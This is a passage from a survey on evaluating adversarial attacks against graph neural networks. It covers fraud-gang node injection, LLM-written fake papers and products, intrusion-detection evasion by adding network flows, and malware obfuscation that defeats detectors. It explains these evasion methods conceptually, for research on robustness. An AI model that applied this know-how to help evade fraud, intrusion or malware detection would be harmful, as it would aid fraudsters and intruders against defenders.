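Models are also easier to compare when they all face the same attacks. The strength of an adaptive attack depends on the person who designs it. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour for a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. A defence may therefore look strong because its examiner gave up early, and defences attacked by different teams may not be comparable.

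But comparability is of little use if the comparison ranks defences in the wrong order. Transferred attacks made several defences look better than an undefended GCN, and adaptive attacks reversed that result. A developer who chose a defence based on the transferred attacks could have ended up with a less robust model than one with no defence. The argument that black-box attacks are realistic also assumes that the attacker doesn't learn about the defence, which is hard to guarantee once it is published.

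There is a stronger case for judging a defence by adaptive attacks than by black-box ones. Black-box results show only how a model fares against attackers who use standard tools and don't study that particular model. A successful black-box attack can still rule out a defence, because an attacker who knows the model could use it too.

Evolutionary search weakens the objection that adaptive attacks aren't comparable. An evaluator can run it on every model with the same number of rounds and candidates, and with each defence intact. The search adapts to each model by using that model's predictions, so nobody has to design a new attack. It still gives only an upper bound on robustness, and a better search may lower the figures again. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore argue that people who propose a defence should bear the burden of proof and make a reasonable effort to break it before they publish.

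## How closely do these settings match deployed systems?

Realism is the main argument left for combining the evasion, inductive and black-box settings, because adaptive attacks measure worst-case robustness better. Zheng and colleagues call this combination the usual case in practice, but they base this on how companies plausibly use such models, not on a survey of deployed systems. Their benchmark also assumes that the company does not retrain the model, that the attacker sees the whole graph and every label except those of the test nodes, that the attacker can make only a few queries, and that a fake node may have any features within a range. Researchers who study a single application have had to check these assumptions against what a fraudster or an intruder can do.

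### Fraud gangs

*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, AAAI 2025) studies groups of fraudsters who add nodes to a graph so that a GNN classifies the group's members as honest. Its examples are patients who get fake diagnoses with a doctor's help, reviewers who post under several names, and people who spread false news from several accounts.

Choi and colleagues ran the attack on three graphs. GossipCop-S contains 16,488 news articles and links those that the same Twitter users shared. YelpChi contains 45,900 reviews, and LifeIns contains 122,792 medical insurance claims from an unnamed company, about 1% of them fraudulent. They grouped the fraudulent nodes into gangs using metadata or links.

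The attacker has the whole graph, some of the labels and a surrogate model. The attack, MonTi, generates the features and links of all the fake nodes at once, whereas most earlier injection attacks add nodes one by one and give each the same number of links. The target models are three GNNs for fraud detection that filter or regroup neighbours because fraudsters tend to link to honest users. The table shows the share of gang members that each detector missed, before and after an attack computed on an ordinary GCN.

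| Graph | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S (news) | 48.0% → 88.4% | 55.6% → 89.4% | 21.7% → 41.3% |
| YelpChi (reviews) | 29.8% → 55.6% | 59.1% → 94.2% | 28.0% → 29.6% |
| LifeIns (insurance) | 16.4% → 18.6% | 16.2% → 19.8% | 15.7% → 27.3% |

MonTi did the least harm on the insurance claims, the only graph that came from a company's own files, even though the budget there allowed four times as many fake nodes relative to the gang's surroundings. Knowing the victim's architecture did not reliably help the attacker, so keeping it secret would have protected the insurer somewhat but not the review site. With a surrogate of the same type as the victim, MonTi made GAGA miss 35.0% of the fraudulent claims, up from 27.3% with a different type, but made PC-GNN miss 69.9% of the fake reviews, down from 94.2%.

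Choi and colleagues also report that large gangs are more dangerous. On the news graph, the share of members that CARE-GNN missed rose from 48.0% to 58.7% for the smallest gangs and from 55.0% to 98.7% for the largest. They measured a gang's size as the number of its members and their direct neighbours, and set the number of fake nodes at 5% of that number, up to a cap. Every gang in the smallest group therefore got exactly one fake node while larger gangs got more, so the comparison mixes the effect of size with the effect of a bigger budget.

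Of the three settings, black-box fits fraud detection best, though this study gives the attacker more knowledge than a real one would have. Nobody outside an insurance company can see all its claims, and the links in LifeIns are relationships that the company's experts defined. A gang knows its own members and accomplices, which is closer to the fragments of the graph available to the attacker in Gao and colleagues' Blackknife. But that attacker can also delete genuine links, such as those between a film and its actors in one of the test graphs, which a fraudster can seldom do.

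This study does not use the inductive setting, because the gang's nodes and links were already in the training graph. Choi and colleagues leave the inductive case to future work, though it would be the natural one for an insurer, which has to decide on a claim when it arrives.

The evasion setting fits only some fraud detectors. Choi and colleagues had to leave out three that cannot process nodes added after training. A company using one of these would have to retrain it before scoring a new account, so any fake accounts would become part of the training data.

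A test closer to deployment would sort the claims by date and train the detector on the earlier ones. The gang would then train a surrogate only on what its members can see and file its genuine and fake claims. Each fake claim would also need features that can occur together. MonTi fixes how many features a fake claim has but does not check this. The evaluator would report false alarms as well as missed fraud, because a detector could catch all the fraud by flagging everyone.

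### Papers and products that need real text

An injection attack on a citation graph usually adds a node, represented by a row of numbers within set limits. A real attacker has to upload a paper, and the defender's encoder turns its text into numbers. *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the benchmark's evasion and inductive settings but makes the attacker supply text. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN with the GTR encoder under the strongest version of each attack.

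| What the attacker injects | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.9% |
| Feature vectors | 31.1% | 38.3% |
| Text reconstructed from feature vectors | 65.8% | 58.6% |
| Text that a language model wrote from instructions | 80.8% | 75.4% |

Lei and colleagues computed harmful vectors, then ran software that guesses the text behind a vector. On Cora, the guessed text, when encoded again, had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 to the intended vector. GTR gives every text a vector of length 1, and only a small part of the vectors of that length correspond to sensible text, whereas the benchmark's range rule permits a much larger space. Adding Chen and colleagues' homophily term to the attack moved the vectors closer to those of genuine papers and raised the similarity to 0.67, but the text remained incoherent.

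For the last row, the language model GPT-3.5 was prompted to write papers that were unlike their neighbours, were off-topic, or mixed all the topics. These papers were readable but did little damage.

Their most successful compromise works with a simpler encoder that records which of 500 common words a text contains. The attacker can then choose the words first and have a language model write a paper around them. Suppose the target uses $k$ of these words, the fake paper uses $m$, and they share $a$. The cosine similarity between them is $a / \sqrt{km}$. If the defender deletes links with similarity $c$ or less, the fake paper needs more than $c\sqrt{km}$ shared words, and the number of words it can take from other subjects is at most

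$$\lfloor m - c\sqrt{mk} \rfloor$$

With $k = m = 20$ and $c = 0.12$, three shared words are enough to pass the filter, so the attacker can choose the other 17 to do harm. A longer list does more harm but makes the paper harder to write. As the list grew, the language models left out more of the required words, and on Cora and Citeseer the attack worked best with about 10% of the vocabulary. Lei and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and the small open model Llama 3 8B. Current models follow such instructions much better, so the limit on list length is probably higher now.

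With the 500-word encoder, the attack reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora from 86.5% to 48.3% when the fake papers cited others at random. When the defender encoded the same fake papers with GTR, accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 78.2%. The attacker therefore needs to know the defender's encoder, a requirement missing from the usual definitions of a black-box attacker. Attacks on feature vectors are designed as if the attacker and the defender use the same encoder.

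A defender who has the text can also classify papers without a GNN. Lei and colleagues had a language model classify papers directly from their text, with or without the text of some neighbours. On Pubmed, it classified 89.8% correctly without neighbours, so injected papers could not affect it. On Cora, its accuracy was 67.9% without neighbours and 78.6% with them. The attack reduced the accuracy with neighbours to 74.8%, which is well below the GCN's 87.2% on the clean graph but far above its accuracy under the strongest attacks.

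#### Without the training labels

Lei and colleagues gave the attacker the benchmark's labels, whereas the attacker in *Navigating the Black Box* has only the labels of some test nodes. The targets were Amazon products that had been classified correctly before the attack, and the attacker linked five fake products to each. A language model wrote descriptions for the fake products, and the attacker kept the descriptions least similar to the target and its neighbours. The table gives the share of targets that the victim model then misclassified. EGNNGuard is a variant of the GNNGuard filter.

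| Attack | Fitness products, GCN | Fitness products, EGNNGuard | History books, GCN | History books, EGNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature vectors (TDGIA) | 39.0% | 5.1% | 40.4% | 16.7% |
| Word lists (from Lei and colleagues) | 8.5% | 4.0% | 16.6% | 14.4% |
| Random text on the right topic | 32.9% | 49.6% | 25.6% | 29.0% |
| Selected text | 73.2% | 78.9% | 25.1% | 33.3% |

Feature vectors lost much of their advantage here, and on the fitness products the selected text did nearly twice as well as they did against the GCN. The two attacks in the first rows rely heavily on a surrogate, and both became weaker when the surrogate was trained on different data from the victim. An attacker without the training labels can therefore be better off writing plausible text than optimising feature vectors. On the history books, however, carefully selected text did no better than random text against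 the GCN. The fitness products have about eight links each on average and the books about 17, so five fake neighbours also have less influence on a book.

The links in these graphs are a bigger problem for realism than the text. Two products are linked if customers often buy or view them together. Anyone can list a fake product, but linking it to a popular one would take many purchases or visits. The experiment adds each fake product's link without requiring any of this activity.

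#### When the fake text enters the training data

*GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) is a poisoning attack on GNNs whose features come from a large language model. The attacker can query the target model but knows nothing about its internals. An evolutionary search scores each candidate fake node by how much it shifts the model's confidence up to two links away and by how central the node would be in the graph.

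With a budget of 5%, searching over links and features together reduced accuracy from 81.0% to 62.0% on Cora and from 75.4% to 66.6% on arXiv. Under the same conditions, the word-list attack of Lei and colleagues reduced accuracy to 65.8% and 67.6%, so the joint search lowered it by one to four points more. On WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, the word-list attack did slightly better.

GraphTextack gives each fake node the encoded features of genuine nodes in a chosen class instead of writing new text. An attacker could imitate this by copying an existing abstract, but a platform that searches for duplicates would catch the copy. The attacker also has to put each candidate in the graph to query its effect on predictions, so the platform would see every discarded candidate as well as the final ones.

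For papers and products, the inductive setting fits because new items arrive all the time, and the evasion setting fits until the model is next retrained. The black-box setting also fits, provided that the attacker doesn't know the encoder. A closer match to deployment would limit the length of the text and encode it with several encoders, some of them unknown to the attacker. It would also count the actions needed to create each link, such as purchases, and repeat the test after retraining with the fake items included.

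### Attacks that must pass through a network

A network intrusion detector looks for malicious traffic among an organisation's computers. Its raw data are flows, which summarise communications between two endpoints, including their duration and byte counts. In the graph, each endpoint is a node and each flow is a link. In *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024) considered an intruder who already controls at least one machine and wants to hide its malicious flows.

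The intruder can't edit the graph directly, because the organisation's own equipment builds it from the traffic. The intruder can only change it by sending traffic, which adds links. Deleting a link would require access to some of the best-protected equipment in the network. Venturi and colleagues also rule out flows with a forged sender, because many networks block them. The remaining changes take little effort, since a single packet is enough to create a flow.

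One study tested two GNNs on recorded traffic from botnets and from attacks on internet-connected devices. E-GraphSAGE classifies links in the graph of flows. LineGraphSAGE first turns each flow into a node and links flows that share an endpoint, which makes the task node classification. With LineGraphSAGE, the attacker cannot choose an injected node's links because the flow's endpoints determine them, so the benchmark's limit of 20 links per fake node would have little relevance.

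On the botnet data, adding one harmless flow from each compromised endpoint made E-GraphSAGE miss most of the malicious traffic. LineGraphSAGE held up better, but in most cases it detected less than half of that traffic once there were more than five extra flows per endpoint. Adding new endpoints did much less damage, and it took at least 100 of them, with several flows to each, to reduce E-GraphSAGE's detection rate consistently. Here, new links between existing nodes are easy to create and do more damage than new nodes, contrary to the benchmark's preference for injected nodes.

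Adding one flow per endpoint can be a larger change than it sounds, because each endpoint is a pair of an address and a port number, so one machine can account for many. In the test data for a botnet called Menti, 201 compromised endpoints sent 204 malicious flows, so one extra flow each nearly doubles the number. In the data for a denial-of-service attack, 202 endpoints sent 4,630 malicious flows, so one extra flow each adds only 4%. Neither detector for that attack lost accuracy. Venturi and colleagues suggest that this was because few endpoints were compromised, but Menti had just as few and its detector's accuracy collapsed. The proportion of extra flows is a better explanation, but it isn't complete, because even 20 extra flows per endpoint didn't affect the denial-of-service detectors.

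Venturi and colleagues changed the features of malicious flows by lengthening them and padding them with junk data. On the botnet data, this cut the detection rate of a random forest, a conventional classifier, to about 10%, but it barely reduced the detection rates of the GNNs.

In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker that has no training data and cannot see the detector's predictions. They call this attacker gray-box, although it knows less than the black-box attacker in the Graph Robustness Benchmark. The same simple attacks still work, so hiding the graph and refusing queries give little protection when any added traffic does damage.

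Galli and colleagues' defence is a form of adversarial training. They trained E-GraphSAGE on ordinary traffic, then trained it further on copies of harmless flows that they had moved to endpoints with few connections. Under attacks that add harmless flows, the average detection rate for Menti rose from 2.7% to 92.6%, the largest improvement they report. None of the hardened detectors was perfect. The test also resembled the training, since both added harmless flows to the graph, and they warn that adversarial training generally works only against attacks like those used in training.

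Hardening a detector can cause more false alarms, which matter more when attacks are rare. Both studies used ten harmless flows for every malicious one. For the Virut botnet, hardening lowered the share of alarms that were correct from 97.9% to 94.7%, which means that the share of harmless flows setting off an alarm rose from about 0.2% to 0.5%. With a thousand harmless flows for every malicious one, about 85% of the hardened detector's alarms would be false, compared with 68% of the original's, so an operator might reasonably prefer the original even though it is less robust.

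Evasion and the inductive setting fit intrusion detection well. Venturi and colleagues excluded transductive models because these need the complete graph before training, which is impractical in production. The attacker's view of the whole graph is the least realistic of the benchmark's finer assumptions. A better-matched evaluation would limit the attacker to adding traffic from machines it already controls. It would also count packets or flows instead of nodes, use a realistic proportion of malicious traffic, and include types of attack absent from training.

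### Attacks that must leave a working program

Malware detection matches the three settings more closely than fraud detection or intrusion detection does. One kind of detector classifies a program's whole control-flow graph, in which the nodes are blocks of instructions and the links are the possible jumps between them. Each new program is a new graph, so the setting is inductive without any special split of the data. The attacker wrote the program, and so also sees all of the graph to be classified.

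Altering malware to evade a detector is difficult because the file must still run and do its harm. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) presents MalGuise, an attack on Windows malware detectors. MalGuise splits blocks of code at function calls, inserts instructions that have no effect, and rebuilds a working file. It evaded learned detectors more than 95% of the time.

*PhantomCall* (2026) applies a similar idea to the function call graph and tests whether the altered programs still behave like the originals. One of the attacks it uses for comparison, SRL, also inserts instructions without effect, but it changes only the control-flow graph and doesn't produce a program. SRL therefore cannot be tested on MalConv, a detector that reads a file's raw bytes, and its output could not infect a computer.

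Of the benchmark's assumptions, the query limit fits anti-virus products worst. Anyone can install one and scan their own file as often as they like, although it will usually return only a verdict. A more realistic evaluation would allow many verdict-only queries, require a file that runs, and scan it again after the vendor updates the product. A limit on how much larger or slower the program may become would be more useful than the usual limits on fake nodes and links.

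### Evidence from systems in use

MalGuise also comes closest to a test on deployed systems. Its success rate against five commercial anti-virus products ranged from 11.29% to 74.97%. It is unknown whether any of the five uses a GNN, so the result is evidence about commercial malware detection in general. All five products resisted the attack better than the learned detectors did, which is a reason for caution about laboratory figures.

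None of these studies documents an attack on a deployed GNN. The insurance claims in Choi and colleagues' work are real, but the detectors are research models the team trained itself, and the intrusion detectors ran on recorded traffic. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that attacks don't happen, because fraudsters have no reason to publish ways past a detector and companies have little reason to announce fraud they discover.

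The fraud graphs contain indirect evidence of real evasion. Choi and colleagues note that fraudsters connect to honest users and imitate their features to avoid notice, and the detectors in the table missed between 16% and 59% of gang members before the MonTi attack. Some of those misses probably occurred because real fraudsters were hiding from whatever checks the platform had at the time. Their camouflage was in the graph before the researchers trained a model on it, so a fraud detector's "clean" accuracy already reflects some manipulation, and an evasion test measures only the effect of a further attack.
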